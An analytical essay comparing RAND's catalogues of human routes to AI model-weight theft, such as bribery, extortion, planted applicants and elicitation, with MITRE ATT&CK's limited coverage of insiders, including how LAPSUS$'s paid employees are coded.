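# Recruited, coerced and planted insiders in AI weight-theft catalogues, and why network intrusion frameworks leave them out

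## What are attack catalogues for, and what counts as a human route?

An attack catalogue lists the ways an intruder can get at something valuable. Security staff use it to decide what to defend, what to watch for and what to test. For companies that build large AI models, the valuable thing is often the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Catalogues of weight theft cover software flaws and stolen passwords, as well as employees who take bribes, give in to threats or join the company on someone else's behalf. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of network intrusion, contains little about such people.

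### Why one set of files is worth stealing

The main catalogue of weight theft is a report by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. It treats the weights as the product of all the computing power, training data and improved methods that go into a model. Building an equal model from scratch requires all of these, but someone who copies the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning its design before training. They may be able to infer the architecture from the files.

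Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model below half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that 2024 price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also avoids the refusals and abuse monitoring that a company can apply when it offers its model over the internet.

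Weights are useful to more thieves than most trade secrets are. A stolen training method helps only a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the theft of research ideas. A weight file gives whoever obtains it a working model at once. Published models are an exception, since there is no value in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

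Frontier weights take up terabytes, which RAND counts in the defender's favour because a company can more easily notice or block a transfer of that size. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not its weights. RAND does list attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers, which need no access to the files. Otherwise somebody has to copy the files, so even a theft that begins with someone approaching an employee in person has to involve a computer system.

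### Techniques and attack vectors

MITRE, a US non-profit research corporation, began ATT&CK for a fairly narrow purpose, which was to give two of its teams a common list of what real intruders do. In 2010 its researchers had set up a monitored part of the company's own network, where one team imitated known intruders and the other tried to spot them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) recount in *MITRE ATT&CK* that success was measured by how well the defenders detected documented behaviour. MITRE released the list to the public in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

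A tactic is an intruder's short-term goal, such as staying inside a network or getting data out of it. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and each one has an identifier. T1078, for instance, is the use of valid accounts, where the intruder logs in as a genuine user. MITRE records which known groups have used each technique, which sensors or logs could reveal it, and what might prevent it.

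Those entries suit the ways people use the list. MITRE's introductory page, *Get Started*, gives four common uses: writing rules that detect an intruder's behaviour, comparing intelligence about attackers, rehearsing a known group's methods against one's own defences, and finding gaps in those defences. MITRE also warns that the list contains only observed behaviour, and advises organisations not to limit themselves to it.

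RAND uses "attack vector" to mean one way of getting closer to the weights, whether or not it involves a computer. Its 2024 list has 38 vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to armed break-in. RAND drew on ATT&CK but used its own structure, partly to focus on weight theft and partly to avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry.

RAND uses its list to work out which defences each security level needs. It asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation was to succeed with each vector for each of five grades of attacker. The lowest grade, OC1, is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The highest, OC5, is a state that commits a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion over several years. If a vector scores above 1 for some grade of attacker, the defences against it belong in the security level with that grade's number. An analyst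 mostly uses ATT&CK to check whether her sensors would detect a known move, whereas a security chief can use RAND's list to see which attackers could manage a given step and therefore which defences to pay for.

A technique or a vector is only part of a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real operations typically chain several vectors, and RAND scores a vector as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when other steps must follow. Persuading an employee to describe how the company stores its checkpoints would count.

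The two catalogues also require different evidence for an entry. MITRE works largely from public reports of incidents, along with some research by people who test defences for a living. RAND looked for real cases too, but it also included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several of them testified to cases that had never become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the strongest states' operations they knew of had stayed secret, which is a good reason for that rule. But the rule also makes the list rely more on opinion. Two of the 32 people interviewed were specialists in insider threats, and views on the human routes varied widely. I would trust the list as evidence that such routes exist much more than I would trust the scores attached to them.

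### What makes a route human

Intelligence services use the term human intelligence for getting information or access through people. RAND uses it for a category of attacks that influence people rather than machines. The category has five vectors, including bribery and extortion, and RAND concedes that its boundaries are fuzzy. A fraudulent email that tricks someone into typing a password also influences a person, but RAND files it under stolen credentials. The practical difference is that after the email, the intruder has the password and continues alone over the network, whereas on a human route, someone with legitimate access does part of the work, whether willingly, under a false impression or out of fear.

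Such a person is an insider, a term that also covers people who cause harm by accident. CERT, the insider-threat research group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, collects cases of insider harm and models how they develop. The institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012) drew on more than 700 cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access" and could use it to harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally", so former staff count too. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise includes unintentional harm. RAND also attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm, but it deals with their mistakes outside the human intelligence category.

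Counterintelligence practitioners, who detect and thwart foreign intelligence services, instead study how an intelligence officer finds, approaches and wins over an employee, often long before the employee takes any files.

### One engineer and a checkpoint

In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company maintains the software that runs a model for customers, and her account can read a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. One evening she logs in with her own password and copies the files to a storage account outside the company. The cases that follow differ only in how she came to do this.

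Suppose first that she is a careless insider who means no harm. She wants to try a faster way of loading the model over the weekend, and the company's test machines are busy, so she copies the weights to her own storage account, forgetting that anyone with the link can open it. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack vector, among the ways of getting round a security system.

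An employee who has resigned and takes the files to get a head start on her own company is a self-interested insider. She acts for herself and on nobody's instructions. A volunteer also makes up her own mind, but she wants someone else to have the files. She might be angry about a lost promotion, or convinced that no single firm should own the model, and write to a foreign consulate to offer them.

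When an employee is recruited, the outside party makes the first approach. A consultant whom the engineer met at a conference pays her for a few harmless market reports, then for internal documents. A year later he asks for the checkpoint. She may or may not know by then whom he works for. RAND stresses that an adversary can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. If she thinks AI is advancing too fast, he can tell her the files will help slow it down.

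The coerced engineer acts under threat. Officials have visited her parents abroad, or the consultant has told her what would happen if her employer learned about the documents she already sold him. The planted applicant worked for the intelligence service before she applied. The service may have helped her become a strong candidate, and she had an ordinary career at the company for years until that evening.

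A case can change from one kind to another. RAND describes adversaries who persuade someone that copying one file is a minor matter, then threaten to report her unless she continues, which turns recruitment into coercion. A deceived employee can look careless because she intends no harm, but she still counts as recruited because she copied the files at the request of someone who had planned it. Whether an insider was a volunteer or a recruit depends on who approached whom, and investigators may have little evidence of that beyond the insider's own account.

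### The same evening in the logs

The six evenings look alike on the company's network because in each one a genuine account reads files it has permission to read, and a large amount of data goes to an outside address. ATT&CK does include the use of valid accounts, but Strom and colleagues note that account use alone would rarely justify an alert without further context, because staff use their accounts all day. The CERT Insider Threat Center described the general problem as insiders who can get past security measures "through legitimate means". Real cases will differ more than these six, since a trained agent might copy the files slowly over months, which a careless engineer has no reason to do. But a self-interested thief can also be patient, so the pattern of copying is a poor guide to motive.

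This similarity partly helps the defender, because a control that stops an engineer from copying the weights works whether the engineer was recruited, coerced or planted. RAND observes that most work with weights does not require free access to the full set, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

The earlier steps happened elsewhere: a letter to a consulate, a dinner at a conference, a bank transfer, a visit to her parents, a false reference. Her employer's sensors would register almost none of this, unless she read the consultant's messages on a work laptop. Yet the six cases call for different defences at these steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tested, among other things, whether a candidate vector required different security measures from other vectors, and the engineer's six histories would pass that test.

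| The engineer as | Who might have noticed something before the copy | What might have stopped her at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Careless insider | A colleague who knew her weekend plan | An approved place to run the test |
| Self-interested insider | Her manager, once she resigned | An end to her access on the day she gave notice |
| Volunteer | Colleagues who heard her complaints | A fair hearing for the grievance |
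| Recruited employee | Anyone who knew about the paid reports | A duty to declare outside work, and training on such approaches |
| Coerced employee | Her family | A way to report the threat without losing her job |
| Planted applicant | Whoever checked her references | Closer checks before hiring |

The attacker's resources can also differ. RAND's third grade of attacker, OC3, includes insiders who act on their own, such as the self-interested engineer, who have real access but far less money and expertise than an intelligence service. A recruited, coerced or planted engineer may have an OC4 attacker behind her, a grade that includes many foreign intelligence agencies and assumes about a hundred experienced people, a year of work and up to $10 million. Such a backer can coach her on how to avoid attention. It can also ask her for something much smaller than the checkpoint, such as plugging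 in a device, and leave the copying to specialists, in which case a control on her own copying never applies. Catching the self-interested engineer ends the attempt, but the consultant still has the names of the recruited engineer's colleagues after the company catches her.

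## Which human routes do weight-theft catalogues list?

The main catalogue of weight theft is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) that sorts 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Six concern machines and data: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI systems, and unusual ways into a network, such as wiretaps. Two more cover physical entry and the company's suppliers. The ninth, human intelligence, has five vectors. Three target individual employees (bribery, extortion and candidate placement), and two target the company itself (organisational leverage and organisationally approved access).

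### Routes through an employee

In the "bribes and cooperation" vector, an adversary pays or persuades someone inside the company to act for it. The insider may think the work is legitimate, for example because a firm has offered to pay them to try a demo product. The vector also includes people who already have a motive, such as an engineer who wants revenge or is committed to a cause, and the adversary can encourage that motive.

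Nevo and colleagues give three examples. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to US policy in Central America, and she spied from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, claimed he did it purely for money, though people who knew him suggested further motives. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors and accused them of passing sensitive military information to China for bribes. All three fit the heading, but it covers both recruited employees and volunteers, and the two groups call for different defences. Training staff to report an approach doesn't help against volunteers, who make the approach themselves.

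Extortion replaces the payment with a threat of injury, prosecution or financial ruin, aimed at the employee or her family and friends. At the mild end, an adversary has a local criminal offer someone $1,000 for a favour. At the other end, a state systematically arrests her relatives, or kidnaps and tortures them. The only example is a 2024 newspaper report that Russia had threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless they spied for it. This fits the definition exactly, but it comes from a war between states, and a software company's situation is different.

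In candidate placement, the adversary trains someone before she applies to the target organisation. Nevo and colleagues consider this much more costly than bribery but more reliable once she is inside. The cost per target may be lower than it looks, because many organisations select on similar criteria. A state can keep a pool of trained people and send one to a company it had not considered when her training began.

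The catalogue's examples of planted insiders are weaker. Kim Philby fits, since he was working for Moscow before he entered British intelligence (the catalogue lists him under MI5, but he served in MI6). Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, passed its work on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union. The entry omits when he began spying, so it does not show whether he was planted.

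Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, does not fit the planted category on the evidence given. The entry mentions only an accusation that she sent confidential materials to China, though the FBI notice it cites announces a four-year prison sentence for stealing Motorola trade secrets before boarding a plane to China. Jin was planted only if someone employed or trained her before Motorola hired her, and neither the entry nor the notice's title mentions such a person. On these facts she could equally have been a volunteer, a recruited employee or a thief acting for herself.

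### Routes through the company

An organisational leverage attack gives the adversary a financial or legal hold over the company. The adversary might make an investment or a grant that looks innocent, and later use it to force the company to give access. An investor might also trick the company by promoting a partnership with another institution whose software then has legitimate access to the company's systems, and the managers may never realise that they have given the adversary access.

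The example is the US Justice Department's 2020 accusation that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei used its legitimate business with US companies to steal their trade secrets. The catalogue presents this as an accusation, and the example fits only loosely, because a business partner can steal secrets without having any hold over the company it deals with.

In organisationally approved access, an outside party pays a company, often covertly, for access to sensitive material, and some or all of the company's leaders know about it. Nevo and colleagues give the example of Carnivore, a tool the FBI used under court authorisation to monitor internet use in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but their account mentions no payment to a company. The footnote for the example leads to an FBI page about Robert Hanssen, not Carnivore.

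Carnivore would better illustrate a different point in the same report. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, but the report also warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

None of the nine examples under the human intelligence heading comes from an AI developer. Six concern people in intelligence services, armed forces or a state laboratory. Montes and Hanssen spied undetected for years inside agencies that specialise in secrets, so there is little reason to think that a young technology firm would have caught them sooner. But foreign services had been trying to get into those agencies for decades, and the examples don't show how often anyone tries the same at an AI company, or how often the employee refuses.

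### How the list and the scores came about

Nevo and colleagues included some vectors because of documented cases and others because of expert opinion. They say that in a few instances they lacked direct evidence and gave an analogous example instead. The entries for the human vectors do not specify the basis for including each one. Public cases would be enough to include bribery, extortion and candidate placement, even without the Jin case. The entry for approved access contains no public case, so its inclusion must rest on expert opinion or on the analogy with Carnivore.

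RAND produced the scores by first asking experts to estimate how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, then showing them the tentative figures and asking for corrections. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could argue with each other in person. Most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the organisers encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave a range or a remark instead of a number. The published figures are therefore judgements about where opinion centred rather than precise averages.

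Nevo and colleagues also discarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that attackers of a certain grade could not use a vector when some of them already had. This is sensible, but it probably pushes up the scores for human routes, because one known success can overturn a low estimate, while the failed recruitments that might lower a high estimate seldom become public.

Each score gives the probability, in bands of 20 percentage points, that one operation by the most capable kind of attacker in the grade succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available security measures. A 1 means up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The probability combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker will accept the cost and the risk. For bribery, the company must employ somebody who would agree,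 and the attacker must be able to reach that person and be willing to risk asking.

| Attacker grade | Bribery | Extortion | Planted applicant | Leverage over the company | Approved access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OC4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The scores rise steeply with the attacker's capability. Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) have little success with any of the five vectors, while the strongest states (OC5) succeed with each more than four times in five. Running unauthorised code is the only other category in which every vector scores 5 for OC5. A security level includes defences against a vector if the attacker category of the same number scores above 1 on it, so defences against bribery, extortion and approved access start at the third level, and defences against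 the other two start at the fourth.

Nevo and colleagues write that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, yet their catalogue scores extortion at 1 for both of the lowest grades, OC1 and OC2. The definitions may explain this. Both grades describe a single person with computer security skills and at most $10,000, and a hacker who works from home may not want to threaten anybody in person. If so, the low scores are a poor guide to what violent criminals could do, because the grades do not describe them well.

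Candidate placement scores 1 at OC3, which includes industrial espionage organisations. A score of 2 would have brought planted applicants into the third security level. However, Nevo and colleagues warn that the scores concern a single operation and that many attempts add up. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 per cent, which still scores 1, seven attempts give 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52 per cent. Real attempts on one company would not be independent, since a failed one may put the company on guard, but attempts spread over several companies come closer to independence.

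These results depend on whom RAND interviewed. The 32 interviewees were 6 government specialists in information security, 6 prominent people from the security industry, 8 senior security staff and 6 other senior staff from frontier AI companies, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. At least 20 of them came from information security. The government group may well have included people who knew about recruitment by foreign services, but RAND does not list that as anyone's speciality. Most interviewees commented on only some of the vectors, so any one score for a human route could be based on only a few people's answers, and the report does not give the number.

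The interviewees mostly agreed about digital attacks, but their views varied widely on human routes, physical access, supply chains and unusual routes into networks. Across the whole list, they agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scores of 3 and 5 for planted applicants and for pressure on companies are therefore doubtful, because they concern human routes at OC4 and OC5.

There was broader agreement, however, that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. The two findings are compatible, because a security chief can be sure that some employee will one day cause serious harm without knowing whether a given intelligence service could bribe one this year. The consensus supports spending on protection against insiders in general, but it gives little help in dividing that money between bribery, blackmail and false applicants.

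### Insiders in the other categories

Nevo and colleagues note that insider threats span many of their nine categories. Social engineering, which includes tricks such as fraudulent emails, is one that falls outside human intelligence. It scores 3 for amateurs, 4 for OC2 and 5 for everyone above. By these estimates, an amateur has a roughly even chance of tricking an employee at an average company and almost no chance of bribing one. The gap is plausible, because a trick can succeed if any one of hundreds of people is briefly inattentive, while a bribe requires a particular person to agree.

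The physical vectors also depend partly on insiders. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 3 for OC3, while evading a building's door controls scores 1 for the same grade. The first score may reflect employees who are already inside, since each score describes the grade's most capable member, but the report gives no breakdown. Planting a portable device, such as a doctored USB cable, scores 4 for OC3 and 2 even for amateurs. An engineer working for a handler could do this in seconds without accessing the weights.

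A planted person can also arrive through a supplier. Nevo and colleagues list an example under vendors with access to information, citing a Yahoo News report on Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. According to that report, the attackers set up several front companies just to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz, where he delivered the software on a USB drive. This is effectively candidate placement, but a company that looked for planted people only among its own job applicants would miss someone placed this way.

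Neither bribery nor any other human vector covers an insider who steals for herself, such as an engineer who copies a checkpoint for her own start-up. The catalogue instead classes her as an attacker, in grade OC3, who would use the other vectors herself. This arrangement is reasonable, but a reader who looks for insiders only in the human intelligence category will find those who serve an outside party and miss those who steal for themselves.

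### Secrets that people carry in their heads

The 2024 catalogue can treat human routes as steps towards a file because nobody can memorise a model's weights. That reasoning doesn't hold when the target is an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same approach to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can exist at once as code, in a design document and in its developers' minds, so guarding the code leaves the other two exposed.

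Valuable insights can also be short. Workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. More elaborate insights, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal. A short idea is easier to pass on, and it is hard to keep secret when many engineers need it for their daily work.

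Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors, seven of them under human intelligence. They keep bribery, extortion, candidate placement and organisational leverage from the 2024 report, but drop organisationally approved access, the vector with the Carnivore example. They also make seduction a separate vector, which the 2024 report mentioned only in passing as a way of making contact. Intelligence services can more easily find and approach particular researchers because the community working on the most advanced models is small and researchers meet at conferences and social events.

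The remaining two routes are former employees and elicitation, and both depend on memory. A former employee may pass on what she knows out of ideology, to advance her career at a competitor, or by accident, perhaps without recognising that it counts as a secret. Exit checks cannot remove that knowledge. The example given is a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national who worked for a major US technology firm, uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a company. But uploading files is different from remembering information, so the case would be a better example of theft by a current employee.

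Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through a conversation whose purpose they do not suspect. It requires no bribe or threat, and the target may never realize it happened. AI researchers are vulnerable to it because their field values open discussion and because the line between publishable knowledge and protected techniques is often unclear even to them. A question at a conference poster session might be enough to learn a technique, but it would be at most a first step toward stealing weights.

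These additions had to meet five criteria. Each vector had to help an attacker get at insights directly, be feasible, need defences that other vectors do not, differ from the 2024 list or need adapting, and be clearly distinguishable to security professionals from the rest. The last criterion is hard to meet with human routes. A consultant who pays an engineer for harmless market reports, and learns from their conversations what her team is working on, is both bribing her and eliciting information from her. If his firm exists only for this purpose, he also belongs under "front operations and ruses", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues file with supply chain attacks. They write that they treat insider threats as a distinct category of vector, but none of their nine categories has that name.

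The workshop, held in San Francisco in May 2025, had 20 participants, ten of them in person, and the researchers interviewed eight experts separately. Three participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, a larger share than the two insider specialists among 32 in the earlier study. Participants' backgrounds seem to have affected their views on advanced physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the measures were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Background very likely affected judgements about recruitment and planted staff too.

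This group consistently put human intelligence at the top of its concerns. It also rated human and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker, whereas the 2024 panel had given amateurs a 1 for every human vector. Part of the difference is due to the target, since an amateur can learn something useful by listening to a careless researcher at a party. Part of it may be due to the scale. In 2024 a 5 meant a better than 80 per cent chance of success. In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pooled experts' yes-or-no ratings and converted them to a five-point scale, so a high score reflects how many experts thought a vector feasible and is a much weaker guide to how often it would work. They refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but it covers dividing secrets among separate teams and contains no scores, so readers cannot compare elicitation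 with bribery, or either of them with its 2024 counterpart.

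## Why does ATT&CK leave most human routes out?

ATT&CK covers what outsiders do on computer networks, and most of what RAND lists under human intelligence happens elsewhere. Strom and colleagues set out MITRE's rules for the catalogue in their design paper, and write that it focuses on how "external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks". They never mention insiders, even to exclude them, so the reasons for the omission have to be inferred from the rules for admitting a technique, some of which would admit bribery.

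### Outsiders on a network

The word "external" excludes the engineer who copies a checkpoint for her own start-up, because she is an insider. It does not exclude a foreign intelligence service that pays an engineer for the same files, because the service is an external adversary using her to compromise the company. The words "within computer information networks" exclude much more, from the consultant's first dinner with the engineer to his request for the files.

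Strom and colleagues name three ideas at the core of ATT&CK. The first is the adversary's perspective, meaning that MITRE describes each move as a step towards the attacker's goal. By itself this favours including bribery, since an intelligence officer planning a theft would weigh a bribe against a fraudulent email. The second is evidence that real attackers use the technique. The third is a level of detail that connects an attacker's actions to a defender's possible responses, such as installing a sensor or changing a system's settings. MITRE's 2020 template for a technique requires the author to name a source of sensor or log data, which nobody could do for a recruitment over dinner. But the template also lets the author record that detection is impossible, so being undetectable would not by itself exclude a technique.

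MITRE's rule on evidence is fairly loose. It accepts techniques that public sources report in real attacks, and also techniques that only private sources report, if the public already knows they exist. At its discretion, it can also accept behaviour that attackers probably use but nobody reports, for example because the source is sensitive, and methods that security testers have published but no known attacker has copied. This is close to RAND's willingness to list a vector on expert testimony, so a shortage of public cases need not have kept bribery out of ATT&CK.

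The choice of sources probably matters more. Strom and colleagues list threat intelligence reports, conference talks, blogs, social media, code repositories and malware samples, but not court records, where many recruitment cases become public. They want sources that the cybersecurity community knows and respects, and they refuse leaked or classified material. Analysts at security companies mostly study malware and logs, so they are unlikely to learn of a bribe unless the payer advertises it or the employee confesses.

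### What happened to PRE-ATT&CK

MITRE used to keep a second catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, which it published in 2017 to cover what attackers do before they get into a network, including deciding what information they need and researching the target. The security company CyCognito counts 15 tactics and 148 techniques in it.

Some of these techniques had little to do with computers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the data. Its entry PRE-T1012 describes an operator receiving orders on key intelligence topics and questions. MITRE marked the technique as not detectable by common defences because defenders normally cannot see this step, though a few agencies and companies may have unique insights.

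MITRE retired the separate catalogue on 27 October 2020, with version 8 of ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2020), two new tactics in enterprise ATT&CK, the part that covers company systems, took over its scope. Reconnaissance covers gathering information about a target, and Resource Development covers acquiring what an attack needs, such as servers and accounts. Both belong to a new platform, PRE, whose techniques take place outside the victim's environment, according to MITRE's *PRE Matrix*. PRE now has 12 techniques under Reconnaissance and 9 under Resource Development.

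MITRE dropped fewer techniques than the fall from 148 to 21 suggests, because in 2020 it also began to group specific methods as sub-techniques under broader ones. Its release notes give no criteria for what to keep and refer readers to a blog post for details. A possible explanation, inferred from the design rules, is that an officer's orders involve no computer that a defender could monitor, and no countermeasure would stop them.

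However, MITRE cannot have strictly required that techniques be visible to the victim. The new tactics include *Gather Victim Identity Information* (T1589), which covers collecting personal details about a target's staff. One of its sub-techniques is gathering employee names, which attackers can often find on social media. An employer is unlikely to notice that someone has read its engineers' public profiles, and MITRE concedes that the wider technique is hard to prevent. If defenders can do so little about this step, it differs from a dinner mainly in that it happens online.

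### RAND's five vectors, row by row

The table compares each of RAND's human vectors with the nearest ATT&CK techniques. A full match would be a technique that describes the same act. A partial match describes one step of the act, or a version that the attacker carries out through computers.

| RAND vector | Nearest ATT&CK techniques | Match | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Compromise Accounts: Email Accounts (T1586.002); User Execution (T1204) | Partial | An employee who copies the files herself |
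| Extortion | Social Engineering (T1684) | Partial | Threats to her or her family over months |
| Candidate placement | Impersonation (T1684.001); Valid Accounts (T1078) | Partial | A trained applicant who uses her own name |
| Organisational leverage | Trusted Relationship (T1199) | Partial | The investment or legal hold |
| Organisationally approved access | None | None | The whole vector |

T1589, *Gather Victim Identity Information*, could also cover the research that precedes the first three vectors. MITRE records there that the group Star Blizzard researched its targets' interests and their social and professional contacts, which is also how a recruiter would begin. But MITRE describes employee names as useful for working out email addresses, writing more believable lures and preparing other intrusion steps. ATT&CK has no technique for recruiting the target as a paid source.

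The match for extortion dates from April 2026, when MITRE created a technique for influencing users to take actions that give an attacker access or information. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) mentions attackers who "threaten repercussions for non-compliance", and it lists recruiting processes among the everyday channels that can make a malicious request look routine. This wording is closer to extortion and candidate placement than that of the other techniques in the table.

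The suggested detection methods are meant for a very different situation. One looks for a suspicious message followed by a rapid, sensitive action that is unusual for the user, such as a change to file sharing. Others look for commands that a user has copied from a chat, or for approvals outside working hours. These would suit an attack in which a caller poses as an executive and demands a password reset within ten minutes. They would probably miss an engineer whose parents were visited by officials and who copied files during working hours over several months. MITRE recommends stricter account policies, audits and user training, but does not suggest a safe way for staff to report a threat.

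MITRE filed the new technique under Stealth because this kind of influence leaves few technical traces. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains that Stealth is one of two tactics that replaced Defense Evasion in version 19. ATT&CK therefore now includes a human method because of its effect on the defender's sensors.

The closest technique to candidate placement is Impersonation. MITRE's LAPSUS$ page, discussed below, lists it as T1656, but *T1684 Social Engineering*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists it as a sub-technique of Social Engineering. An analyst could use it for the North Korean remote workers who get jobs at Western companies under false identities, and add Valid Accounts for their use of employer-issued logins.

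A thief who phones the help desk in an employee's name and then logs in with that employee's password would get the same two codes as the remote worker, although the defence is a stricter help desk in the first case and a closer check before hiring in the second. The codes omit the interview and the employer's creation of an account for the intruder. An applicant who gives her real name and has real qualifications doesn't fit Impersonation, and her use of her own account looks like any colleague's.

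Trusted Relationship covers access through an organisation already connected to the victim. RAND's investor would eventually need such a connection, because the investor promotes a partner whose software then gets into the company's systems. ATT&CK would cover that connection but not the investment that produced it. Approved access has no counterpart in ATT&CK because the company's own leaders let the outsider in, so there is no intrusion to describe.

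Later changes to ATT&CK have made little difference. OffSeq's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* describes the October 2025 release as an update to detection guidance, mobile devices and industrial control systems. For version 20 (13 October 2026), MITRE's *Updates* (2026) highlights techniques that involve AI and new records of attacks, including an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Its summary does not mention insiders.

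### How LAPSUS$'s paid employees appear

MITRE has documented at least one group that bought access to its targets. LAPSUS$, a criminal group active since at least mid-2021, steals data and threatens to publish it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the group ask on Telegram for employees' logins at particular companies, in industries that included telecoms, software and gaming. *Who is Lapsus$?*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes the members as teenagers who used old, simple methods. They sometimes recruited an insider and then used remote desktop tools to reach sensitive data.

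The January 2024 version of MITRE's *LAPSUS$* (2022) covers insiders in two entries. It lists payments to employees, suppliers and business partners for credentials under T1586.002, the compromise of email accounts. It lists recruited employees and contractors under T1204, User Execution, which normally means a user opened a malicious file or link. These recruits gave LAPSUS$ their credentials and approved the login prompt that followed, or installed remote management software on a work computer.

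Both codes are defensible, since LAPSUS$ did obtain accounts and users did run software for it. But the employees LAPSUS$ paid had agreed to help, unlike the owner of a hijacked mailbox or a user who opens a malicious file by mistake. MITRE's short descriptions mention this, but an analyst who compares groups only by technique number would miss it. She could not count the groups that bribe staff, because the same numbers also cover groups that never paid anybody.

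Elsewhere on the page, MITRE uses a more exact code for a similar purchase. LAPSUS$ also bought credentials and session tokens (the data that keep a user logged in) from criminal forums, which MITRE lists under the sub-technique Purchase Technical Data (T1597.002). MITRE therefore codes buying a password from a stranger as a purchase, but buying it from the employee it belongs to as a compromised account.

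The loss matters for defence. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails does not stop an employee who wants the money, and the second login check fails when she approves the prompt herself. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advised companies to log remote connections thoroughly, keep good help-desk records and look for anomalies in remote access. Like the ATT&CK codes, that advice addresses the hours after the sale. Before the sale, an employer could warn staff about such offers, give them a way to report one, and look for its own name in the group's advertisements.

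LAPSUS$ also casts some doubt on RAND's scores, which give the two weakest grades of attacker at most a 20 per cent chance of success with a bribe. Its teenage members bribed employees successfully using simple methods. But they worked as a group, while both grades describe a single person. They also wanted a password, which an employee may sell more readily than a copy of the company's main product, and they made an open offer to staff at many companies. The case shows that bribery can be cheap, but it is weak evidence about the chance of success at any one company.

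### Would bribery pass MITRE's own tests?

The main argument for the omission is that defenders can act only on what they can observe. A network analyst could do nothing with an entry for a bribe in a restaurant, because she would have no data for a detection rule, and she already has hundreds of techniques to work through. Strom and colleagues explain that ATT&CK had become so large that some techniques were hard to understand, and that one aim of the sub-techniques was to reduce the number of techniques to a manageable level. When MITRE considers a new technique, it asks whether a separate entry would be useful to ATT&CK's users.

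The other argument is that speculative entries would weaken the catalogue's authority, which depends on its link to real incidents. This is persuasive for RAND's two organisational vectors, for which even RAND found no close public example. It is much weaker for bribery, which MITRE has already documented in the catalogue.

Strom and colleagues list six things to consider when deciding whether a behaviour deserves its own entry: its objective, how the attacker performs it, who uses it, what it requires, how to detect it and how to prevent it. Paying an employee for credentials has the same objective as hijacking her mailbox, but the other five differ to some degree. The attacker makes an offer instead of breaking in, and needs a willing employee instead of a weak password. A defender might notice the offer on Telegram, and countermeasures include a reporting channel, which wouldn't help against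 a hijacked mailbox.

They give two examples of such decisions. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a website's database, did not get its own entry because its variants were detected and prevented in similar ways and it fitted within an existing technique for attacks on public-facing software. Process injection, which hides hostile code inside a running program, did get one because many groups used it and its core behaviour was distinct.

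Bribery for credentials is distinct enough, but LAPSUS$ is only one group, so MITRE could reasonably wait for more cases. It could also make bribery a sub-technique of an existing entry, which would add little work for analysts. The same tests lead to a different result for an employee who copies the weights on a handler's instructions, because all she does on the network is use her own account.

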